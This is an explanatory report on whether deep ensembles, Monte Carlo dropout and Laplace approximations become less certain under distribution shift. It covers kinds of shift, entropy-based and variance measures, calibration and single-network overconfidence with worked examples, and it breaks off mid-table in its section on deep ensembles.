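# Do deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations become less certain under distribution shift?

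## What it means for uncertainty to rise under distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "normal" or "arrhythmia" for a heart recording. Most current classifiers for images and signals are neural networks, which output a probability for each class. The probabilities sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Developers train the network on labelled data and then run an internal validation, a test on held-out data from the same source. In use, the classifier may receive data from a different source, such as another hospital or camera. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

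Accuracy often falls under distribution shift, and the fall can go unnoticed because nobody has the correct labels at hand outside a test. Any warning would have to come from the classifier's own output. An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to one prediction, meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. A hospital, for example, could act on predictions with low uncertainty and pass the others to a doctor. This protects patients only if uncertainty rises on the unfamiliar data where the classifier makes errors.

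Three common methods estimate uncertainty by making several predictions for the same input and comparing them. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off a random set of units each time. The Laplace approximation draws several sets of weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. Whether these estimates rise under distribution shift depends partly on the kind of shift, which measure of uncertainty is used and what "rise" means.

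### What can change in the data

A data distribution describes how often each kind of input $x$ occurs, $p(x)$, and how likely each class $y$ is for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$. A trained network receives only $x$, so a shift can affect its uncertainty only by changing the inputs.

Noise, blur or a bad electrode contact corrupts an input without changing its correct class. This is usually called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when brightness and contrast differ. Because the inputs differ, the model's uncertainty can change too.

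External validation tests a classifier on data from a new source with the same classes, such as a second hospital. The equipment and the patients differ, so this too is largely covariate shift, but the class proportions usually change as well. If only the proportions change, no recording is of an unfamiliar type, and each gets the same uncertainty value it would have got before. The average uncertainty over the whole set can still change, because the set now holds more or fewer hard cases.

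*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes as a separate kind of change, called semantic shift, which can occur with or without covariate shift. Every prediction on a new class is wrong, since the correct class is not among the labels the network can choose. Uncertainty could rise in response, but training does not force it to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The network has learned features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane has one of those features, the network can assign it to "dog" with high probability, however little it resembles a dog overall. The network's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels applies, not whether the image belongs with the training data.

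Models can assign low uncertainty to many unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images. On average, more than 60% of the images from other datasets also passed because their uncertainty was low. The scores came from single networks, so we can't infer from this figure how the three methods in this report would perform.

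The last kind of shift, often called concept shift, is a change in what the labels mean. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a model that predicts "remission" or "complications" for flu patients. The people assigning the labels later start to count other things as complications, so the right answers change even though the patients look the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the extreme case, in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", and points out that nobody could tell this from no change by looking only at the inputs.

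*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the general argument that a monitoring value that depends only on $x$ has the same distribution as long as $x$ does, even if $p(y \mid x)$ changes. This also applies to MC dropout, because the randomness it adds does not depend on the new labels. If two hospitals define a diagnosis differently, some of the accuracy a model loses when moved from one to the other comes from a change in $p(y \mid x)$. The method is not at fault if its uncertainty stays flat in response to that change, because no method that uses only $x$ could detect it.

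A signal computed from inputs can miss a shift that destroys accuracy and flag one that barely affects it. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows both in an experiment with a monitor that watches the inputs to TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. The monitor doesn't measure predictive uncertainty, but the same limit applies. Changing the meaning of the labels destroyed accuracy, yet the monitor's detection rate was the same as without any shift. Changing the class proportions barely affected accuracy, but the monitor detected the change wherever it altered the distribution of inputs.

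Authors use different names for the types of shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses "semantic shift" to cover both new classes and changes in what labels mean. "Out-of-distribution (OOD) data" can mean anything from images of an unknown class to scans from a nearby hospital, so two studies that both report results "on OOD data" may have tested quite different things.

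### From several predictions to one number

Suppose a method produces $M$ predictions for one input with $K$ possible classes. Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability of class $k$ in prediction $m$, and let $\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}$ be the average. Nearly every measure that researchers compute from these probabilities is one of five quantities.

The *maximum probability* is $\max_k \bar p_k$, the averaged probability of the predicted class. It measures confidence, so subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty estimate.

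*Predictive entropy* uses all the averaged probabilities:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k .$$

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. Values from different studies may not be directly comparable, because some studies use natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats), some divide by the maximum, and the maximum depends on the number of classes (1 bit for two classes, 3.32 bits for ten).

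*Average entropy* reverses the order of the two operations. It takes the entropy of each prediction and then the mean:

$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Researchers read it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to noise or ambiguity in the data.

*Mutual information* is the difference:

$$I = H(\bar p) - A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{m,k}\log_2\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}.$$

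The difference equals the right-hand side, which is the average distance of the individual predictions from their mean. It is zero exactly when all $M$ predictions agree. Researchers treat it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part due to the model's lack of knowledge. They reason that the training data determine the answer where the predictions agree and leave it undetermined where they differ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes this split of total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts as standard.

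*Variance* measures disagreement more directly. For class $k$ it is

$$V_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_{m,k}-\bar p_k)^2 .$$

With more than two classes, researchers have to choose which variance to report. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reviewed 53 papers on signals such as heart and brain recordings in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*. They list the variance of the predicted class and the average over all classes as two options, and complain that researchers often don't explain how they calculated the variance they report. The total variance for each class, $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, can also be split into $V_k$ and the average of $p_{m,k}(1-p_{m,k})$ (*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, 2026).

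Three small cases show how these behave. Each has two classes and three predictions, and the first column gives the probability of the first class.

| Three predictions | Maximum probability | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.387 | 0.613 | 0.160 |

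If the top row represents predictions on familiar data, a shift to the middle row doubles total uncertainty, although the three predictions still agree perfectly. The formulas classify all of the increase as aleatoric, so somebody monitoring mutual information would see no change. A shift to the bottom row raises total uncertainty to almost the same level (1.000 against 0.971), but most of it now comes from disagreement between the predictions. A rise in total uncertainty is therefore not enough to tell whether using several predictions added anything that one network could not have supplied.

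Epistemic uncertainty can also rise while total uncertainty stays the same. Three predictions of 0.5 give a total of 1 bit and a mutual information of zero. Moving from these to the predictions in the bottom row raises epistemic uncertainty by 0.613 bits but leaves the total at 1 bit. Two studies of the same method on the same data could therefore both be right if one reported a rise in epistemic uncertainty and the other reported no rise in total uncertainty.

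A damaged input may appropriately raise either kind of uncertainty, depending on the damage. De Jong and colleagues count a disconnected lead as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because the signal is gone and no expert could recover it. They count baseline drift, a slow wander of the recording, as epistemic because it only obscures the signal, and a better model could still use it.

### Three senses of "rise"

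In its weakest sense, "uncertainty rises under shift" means that average uncertainty is higher on the new data than on the old. A handful of inputs can raise the average. Suppose uncertainty on familiar inputs averages 0.1 bits and never exceeds 0.9. If 95% of the new inputs follow the same pattern and the other 5% jump to 1 bit, the average rises by 45% to 0.145 bits, even though most inputs show no sign of the shift.

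A stricter requirement is that the values separate new cases from old ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen new case has a higher value than a randomly chosen old one. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. In the previous example, it is only 0.525.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used other image sets as the new data. With CIFAR-100, which has different classes, mutual information gave an AUROC of 0.829 for MC dropout, 0.860 for the deep ensemble and 0.845 for the Laplace approximation. The ensemble's 0.860 means that in 14 of 100 random pairs of one familiar and one new photograph, the familiar one had the higher value. When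 they replaced mutual information with a measure of disagreement only about which class ranks first, the figures dropped to 0.702, 0.762 and 0.808 respectively, and the Laplace approximation moved from second place to first. Changing the measure lowered dropout's AUROC by 0.127, about four times the 0.031 gap between dropout and the ensemble under mutual information. Hofman and colleagues warn that this kind of AUROC reflects the particular type of shift in the test as well as the quality of the measure.

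The AUROC has two blind spots that matter later. It depends only on the order of the values. If every familiar input had a value of 0.10 and every new one 0.11, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, and no doctor would be any the wiser about how many of the new predictions to distrust. It also penalises uncertainty that is entirely justified. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so several labels could be right, and a network ought to be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar but ambiguous images with images of new classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6. (Some studies use the same statistic to separate wrong predictions from correct ones. That is a different test with a different answer, and arguably the more useful one.)

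The most demanding sense of "rise" is that uncertainty goes up by as much as accuracy goes down. This is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: among predictions with a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To measure it, researchers sort $n$ predictions into $B$ bins by maximum probability, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE),

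$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from the weaker senses. A classifier has 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.95 at its home hospital. At a second hospital, its accuracy is 70% and its average confidence is 0.85. Uncertainty, measured as one minus confidence, has tripled from 0.05 to 0.15, and it may well have an excellent AUROC. But the error rate has risen sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.30, and the ECE at the second hospital is at least 0.15 whatever bins are used. Someone who took the probabilities there at face value would expect half as many mistakes as the classifier makes.

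ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so de Jong and colleagues recommend reporting a signed version beside it. A low ECE also does not guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate. If a classifier were 70% accurate at the second hospital and gave every prediction there a confidence of 0.7, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence could not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. ECE also applies only to probabilities. A mutual information of 0.2 bits has no observed frequency to match, so there is no direct way to tell whether epistemic uncertainty has risen *enough*. One can only test whether it ranks cases well, or whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset still works on the next.

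### When uncertainty should stay where it is

Uncertainty that stays flat under distribution shift can be correct. If a network classifies scans from a new machine as accurately as scans from the old one, calibrated confidence should stay the same on average. If total uncertainty rose anyway, the classifier would become underconfident, and doctors would spend time checking predictions that were fine. If an external dataset has clearer cases than the original, uncertainty should fall.

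Li and colleagues go further and argue that making a network robust to shift conflicts with using its probabilities to detect shift. Engineers design networks so that harmless changes to the input do not change the output; a convolutional network, for example, largely ignores where in the picture an object sits. A network that succeeds at this gives the same probabilities on shifted data, so those probabilities cannot be used to detect the shift. No uncertainty method removes this conflict. Robustness plainly matters more for an uncertainty estimate as defined above, which is a number meant to track errors. Detecting any change of scanner requires a different method that examines the inputs directly.

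A change in uncertainty cannot be interpreted without knowing how accuracy changed. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue the same point on theoretical grounds in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. A model's uncertainty describes its predictive distribution, while its performance depends on how that distribution relates to real outcomes, which only outside data can establish.

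### The dispute over the entropy split

Dividing total uncertainty into average entropy and mutual information is convenient but has drawn serious criticism. The main objection, raised by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is that mutual information measures conflict between predictions, which is not the same as ignorance. In a two-class problem, predictions spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1 usually represent knowing nothing, so epistemic uncertainty ought to be at its maximum. But mutual information is only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, and average entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the predictions are exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1, even though ruling out every probability in between requires considerable knowledge.

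Wimmer and colleagues also object that the aleatoric estimate depends on what the model has learned. Collecting more of the same data does not remove the noise in it, yet in three of their four experiments on training-set size, average entropy started high and fell as the training set grew. The worked cases above show a similar problem. Between the top and bottom rows, average entropy drops from 0.469 to 0.387 bits while total uncertainty more than doubles. If average entropy measured only the ambiguity of the input, this drop would mean that the input became less ambiguous as the predictions diverged.

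People want to know how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited further data and how much would vanish. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that average entropy and mutual information still have some use as estimates of these two amounts, respectively, but can be far off because they are computed from a model with limited data. They also call misleading the often-repeated claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on inputs unlike the training data.

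Under the same distribution shift, both the level of uncertainty and its split into epistemic and aleatoric parts can depend on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained a ten-member deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested both on random polygons with three to five corners. Total uncertainty rose in both. Almost all of the increase was epistemic for the Laplace approximation, while the ensemble's increase was divided between the two parts. Total uncertainty on the polygons was about five times as high for the Laplace approximation as for the ensemble.

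According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, the class-by-class variance split, an alternative to the entropy measures, avoids the formal defects that Wimmer and colleagues identified. New proposals continue to appear, including *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), which builds on work by Bickford Smith and colleagues. None has replaced entropy in the experiments that compare the three methods. De Jong and colleagues still recommend the entropy measures as the best established, but advise treating the two parts as best estimates because current methods cannot separate them cleanly. Total uncertainty is more reliable. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, it behaved fairly sensibly throughout, and the errors were mostly in how it was divided into its two parts.

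## How a single network's confidence changes on unfamiliar inputs

Deep ensembles, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation all average several predictions, so anything that makes a single pass through a network more or less confident on unfamiliar inputs carries over to the average. Even without an uncertainty method, a single network often becomes less certain under distribution shift, but its confidence can also rise or stay the same.

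### From features to probabilities

A network's layers turn an input into a list of numbers $z$, its features. Each feature measures how strongly the input shows some pattern that helped to separate the classes in training. The last layer computes a raw score for each class $k$, called a logit, as a weighted sum $\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The weights $w_k$ and the bias $b_k$ stay fixed after training. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities:

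$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}} .$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them cancels out. With two classes, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the first logit minus the second.

Suppose a network separates dogs from cats with one feature for dog patterns and one for cat patterns. The "dog" logit is the dog feature minus the cat feature, the "cat" logit is the reverse, and the biases are zero.

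| Input | Features (dog, cat) | Logits (dog, cat) | Probability of "dog" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | 2.0, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 0.953 | 0.275 |
| Blurred photograph of the dog | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.769 | 0.781 |
| Dog photograph with all pixel values tripled | 6.0, 1.5 | 4.5, −4.5 | 0.9999 | 0.002 |
| Airplane that activates the same features | 2.0, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 0.953 | 0.275 |

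Blur weakens both features, so the gap shrinks and entropy nearly triples. Tripling the pixel values widens the gap and lowers entropy. The airplane gets the same output as the dog because the output depends only on the features, which are the same for both images.

### Weakened features

Image networks often respond more weakly to unfamiliar images. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that classifiers notice new classes mainly because familiar features are missing, not because they detect new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features exceeded a threshold of 1. Images of the six known classes activated about 10 features on average, and images of the other four activated about 6. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes the large features of familiar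 images partly to training, because the loss rewards large logits on those images.

To check that the missing features described the object and not the background, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object out of photographs and recorded which features changed. They then examined the new-class image with the lowest top logit. They traced 7.5 points of the shortfall to object-dependent features, and 6.2 of those points came from features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class.

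A lower top logit would not raise entropy if the other logits fell by the same amount. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the other logits tend to be higher on unfamiliar images, which narrows the gap further. This held for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and for two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that this also happens when the classes stay the same. Its eight datasets included shifts from photographs to sketches, from product pictures to clip art, and to reviews by new users. The more easily a simple model could tell the new data from the training data, the closer the network's average prediction came to a constant. For a classifier, that constant roughly matched the class proportions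 in the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers. Features of training inputs lie mostly along a few directions that the next layer's weights respond to. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so their signal weakens further at each layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which roughly reproduce the class proportions. The test on reviews probably exaggerates the effect, because they kept only new examples that the classifier got wrong, and wrong predictions tend to have low confidence anyway.

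If predictions revert to the class proportions in the training data, the entropy of those proportions limits how far uncertainty can rise. With two equally common classes, the limit is 1 bit. If 95% of the training recordings are normal and 5% show an arrhythmia, the limit is 0.286 bits, barely above the 0.275 bits for the ordinary dog photograph. A network trained on such data could detect no signal and still look fairly certain that every recording is normal.

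Even with balanced classes, uncertainty can rise much too little on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on other datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 itself, where it was 91% accurate. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its average confidence was 0.800, although every prediction was wrong because none of its ten classes was a digit. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Confidence fell less when the new data looked more like the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.821 on handwritten letters but 0.492 on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

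Weakened features can raise uncertainty on known classes too. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred out the known objects, the AUROC for distinguishing them from new ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. They count this as a failure, since the blurred objects were not new. This drop matters less for an uncertainty estimate meant to track errors, because a classifier is likely to misclassify an object that has been blurred out.

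### Inputs that strengthen the features

The tripled photograph is an example of a general result about networks built with ReLU, the function $\max(0,t)$. A ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a linear function plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

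Hein and colleagues consider what happens when an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave one and enter it again later. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually stay in a single region for good. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$\ell_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k ,$$

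where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others at a constant rate, the constants $a_k$ stop mattering, and its probability approaches 1.

The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and average or max pooling. It requires that no region has a $V$ with identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The result holds for almost every $x$, except where there is an exact tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. A more restrictive assumption is that inputs can grow without limit, since pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, instead approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

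Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters in practice. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that scaled-up inputs are the obvious outliers in a two-dimensional diagram but not in images, text or audio, whose values have fixed limits. However, Hein and colleagues found high confidence on noise even within fixed limits. They multiplied random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. After they brought the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. The risk is clearer for signals without fixed limits. For example, the values in a heart recording are a thousand times larger in microvolts than in millivolts, unless the software normalises them.

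The theorem does not contradict Kang and colleagues, because their theoretical analysis limits the size of the input. They also found exceptions to their pattern. Features grew on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to change the prediction. Features also grew when a network that predicts age from faces received images with impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels). Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles, since its predicted ages rose with the noise. Whether a corruption raises or lowers confidence can therefore depend on whether it resembles something the network uses to make predictions.

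The theorem applies to each network in an ensemble and to each pass of MC dropout, because a ReLU network with some units switched off is still a ReLU network. If all the networks or passes become confident in the same class, their average does too, so averaging does not necessarily prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, as with the airplane in the table. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes it to training, which lets the network discard any part of the input that does not help separate the known classes. If the discarded part is what distinguishes an airplane from a dog, the difference is lost before the last layer. Neural collapse is a different effect, in which inputs of one class get nearly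 identical features. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the two, but neural collapse on familiar classes does not by itself give an airplane the same features as a dog.

When a new class resembles a known one, classifiers are especially likely to mistake it, with high confidence, for the known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Dietterich and Guyer point out that a photograph showing a known object beside a new one can cause the same problem, because the known object activates all the features that the network expects.

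Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the failure comes from overlapping features. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The entropy of a single network gave an average AUROC of 0.884. Replacing entropy with an estimate of how common each combination of final features was in the training data raised this to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 0.042 to errors in how softmax uses the features, including that it doesn't separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous familiar ones, and the remaining 0.074 below a perfect score to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features.

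The second figure is probably an upper bound, because it assumes that the density estimate made perfect use of the features. There is reason to doubt this assumption because, according to Li and colleagues, the best way to measure distance between features depends on the unfamiliar data, which nobody has in advance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes a distance measure that detects unfamiliar images less well when their features shrink. When the experimenters halved the size of those features, the detector accepted every unfamiliar image as familiar.

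Better features can reduce the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues found almost no overlap in networks pretrained on ImageNet, and entropy alone reached an average AUROC of 0.995. But that test compared subjects as different as satellite images, pets and bean plants, so it provides little evidence about recordings of the same diseases from two hospitals.

Feature collapse also limits how much an uncertainty method can help. If the method varies only the weights after the features, it gives the airplane and the dog identical values however many samples it draws. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expect only modest gains from modelling epistemic uncertainty on top of existing features. They think an ensemble's members need to learn different features to do much better.

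### Why temperature scaling cannot respond to shift

Networks can be overconfident even on familiar data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this happens because a network can still reduce the loss by making its predictions more confident after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that minimizes the average negative log probability of the correct labels on a held-out set. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because it preserves the order of the logits.

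Suppose predictions like the one for the ordinary dog are right only 88% of the time. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the logit gap from 3 to 2 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.881, which is close to that accuracy. The blurred dog then gets 0.690, the tripled photograph 0.998 and the airplane 0.881. All four predictions are less confident than before (the tripled photograph only slightly), but the airplane still gets the same probability as the ordinary dog. Scaling up the pixels further would fully offset the effect of the temperature, since $T$ is fixed and the logits can keep growing.

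Temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out set and the later test data come from the same distribution. If the network were right about only 60% of blurred dogs, the correct temperature for them would be about 3, not 1.5. A temperature fitted on the original data still works on shifted data if confidence happens to fall along with accuracy, but fitting doesn't ensure this, and it often fails on corrupted images. To get an ideal policy for withholding predictions, Kang and colleagues fitted the temperature on the shifted data itself, which requires labels that a hospital usually doesn't have. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) proposes a temperature that varies from input to input.

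Temperature scaling doesn't help with separation in a two-class problem either. It shrinks the gap between the two logits by the same factor for every input, so the order of the uncertainty values and the AUROC stay the same. With more classes, the order can change somewhat.

### The single network as a baseline

Some of the rise in uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs occurs even with a single network, so any uncertainty method has to be compared with that network's entropy. Pearce and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 in published tests of single networks on unfamiliar datasets. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05 to the AUROC.

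Using only its maximum probability, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network told CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.856, almost the same as the 0.860 of Hofman and colleagues' deep ensemble. The two studies used different networks and different measures, so the similar scores don't show that the ensemble was useless. Measuring what it added would require comparing it with its own members.

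*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reports that entropy detects new classes better than maximum probability in most cases, so a comparison between a single network and another method should use the same measure for both. The single network's results also depend on its training data. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) reports that Pearce and colleagues found fairly good results on datasets with few ambiguous images, but that softmax entropy could not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in experiments on more ambiguous data.

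Mutual information can fall even as total uncertainty rises. Suppose two networks give the ordinary dog logit gaps of 4 and 2, and blur weakens the features of both to 40%, leaving gaps of 1.6 and 0.8. Total uncertainty more than doubles, from 0.361 to 0.793 bits, but mutual information falls from 0.032 to 0.020 bits because the two logit gaps are closer together. The whole increase is in average entropy. For mutual information to rise, the networks would have to react differently to the blur.

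## Deep ensembles: disagreement among separately trained networks

A deep ensemble relies on separate training to make its networks' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs. The networks share a design and training data, but each starts from different random weights. Training doesn't force them to agree on inputs unlike the training data, so they often disagree there. Disagreement isn't guaranteed, though, and sometimes they all give the same wrong answer.

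### Training and averaging the members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this procedure:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, which means that no prediction does better on average than the true probabilities. The usual classification loss, the negative log probability of the correct label, qualifies.
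2. Create $M$ copies of the network with different random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy on the whole training set, in its own random order and independently of the others.
4. For a new input, average the $M$ sets of class probabilities.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds training inputs altered slightly to increase the loss. It helped on some datasets, but they did not consider it strictly necessary.

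Older ensemble methods often train each member on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the training set and has the same number of examples. Each member is therefore trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and random ordering of the training data were enough to get good results.

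An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much computation to train and run as one network. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that five members are still common in practice because the gains diminish beyond that.

An ensemble's averaged prediction is always at least as uncertain as its members' predictions are on average, because the difference between the two is the mutual information, which is never negative. This is also true on familiar inputs, so a test of whether an ensemble responds to distribution shift has to show that its uncertainty rises more on shifted data than on familiar data.

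### Early tests on unknown classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on NotMNIST, which has letters in images of the same size. Deep ensembles and MC dropout both had low entropy on digits. On letters, entropy rose much faster as they added members to the ensemble than as they added dropout passes, and dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero. They saw the same pattern when they trained on photographed house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. They also trained networks only on ImageNet's dogs and tested ensembles but not dropout. Uncertainty on other images again improved as the ensemble grew.

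They then mixed digits and letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold. MC dropout made many errors even at high thresholds, while the ensembles made far fewer. This result would matter more than the average entropy to a hospital that accepted only confident predictions.

As expected from the familiarity trap, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. They disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit.

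These tests established deep ensembles as a strong baseline, but the shifts were large and obvious. The entropy histograms also show a rise without measuring how well entropy separates letters from digits.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs for the training inputs. A large network can fit those inputs in many ways, and the random starting weights influence which solution it reaches. The solutions agree where the data constrain them and may differ elsewhere.

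Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how different these solutions are. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. The weights of two networks from different starts were almost orthogonal, about as unrelated as two random lists of numbers. But different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted how often two networks predicted different labels. Versions of one network saved during the same training run mostly agreed, while networks from different starts disagreed much more.

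They then compared separate training with four ways of varying one trained network: dropout, two Gaussian distributions over the weights, and steps in random directions. Any of these four can increase disagreement by making the network less accurate, so they compared disagreement at similar levels of accuracy. Separately trained networks disagreed more, and the difference was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

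Fort and colleagues explain this by the shape of the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data and a prior. The posterior has many separate peaks, or modes. Dropout and the Gaussian distributions sample weights around one peak, while training from different random starts reaches different peaks. The result is only indirect evidence about the Laplace approximation, because Fort and colleagues estimated their Gaussians from how the weights moved late in training, while the Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss.

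### When the members are wrong together

Separate peaks do not guarantee separate mistakes. Suppose a network scores each photograph for shape and for fur texture. In the training data both scores are 3 for every dog and −3 for every cat. Member $m$ computes the logit gap between "dog" and "cat" as

$$g_m = a_m s + (1-a_m)\,t ,$$

where $s$ is the shape score, $t$ is the texture score and $a_m$ is how much the member relies on shape. On the training photographs, $g_m$ is 3 or −3 whatever the value of $a_m$. The predictions there are identical, so the photographs cannot determine whether the member should rely on shape or texture.

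Now a dog with cat-like fur arrives, with $s = 3$ and $t = -3$.

| Reliance on shape in five members | Input | Probabilities of "dog" | Total (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
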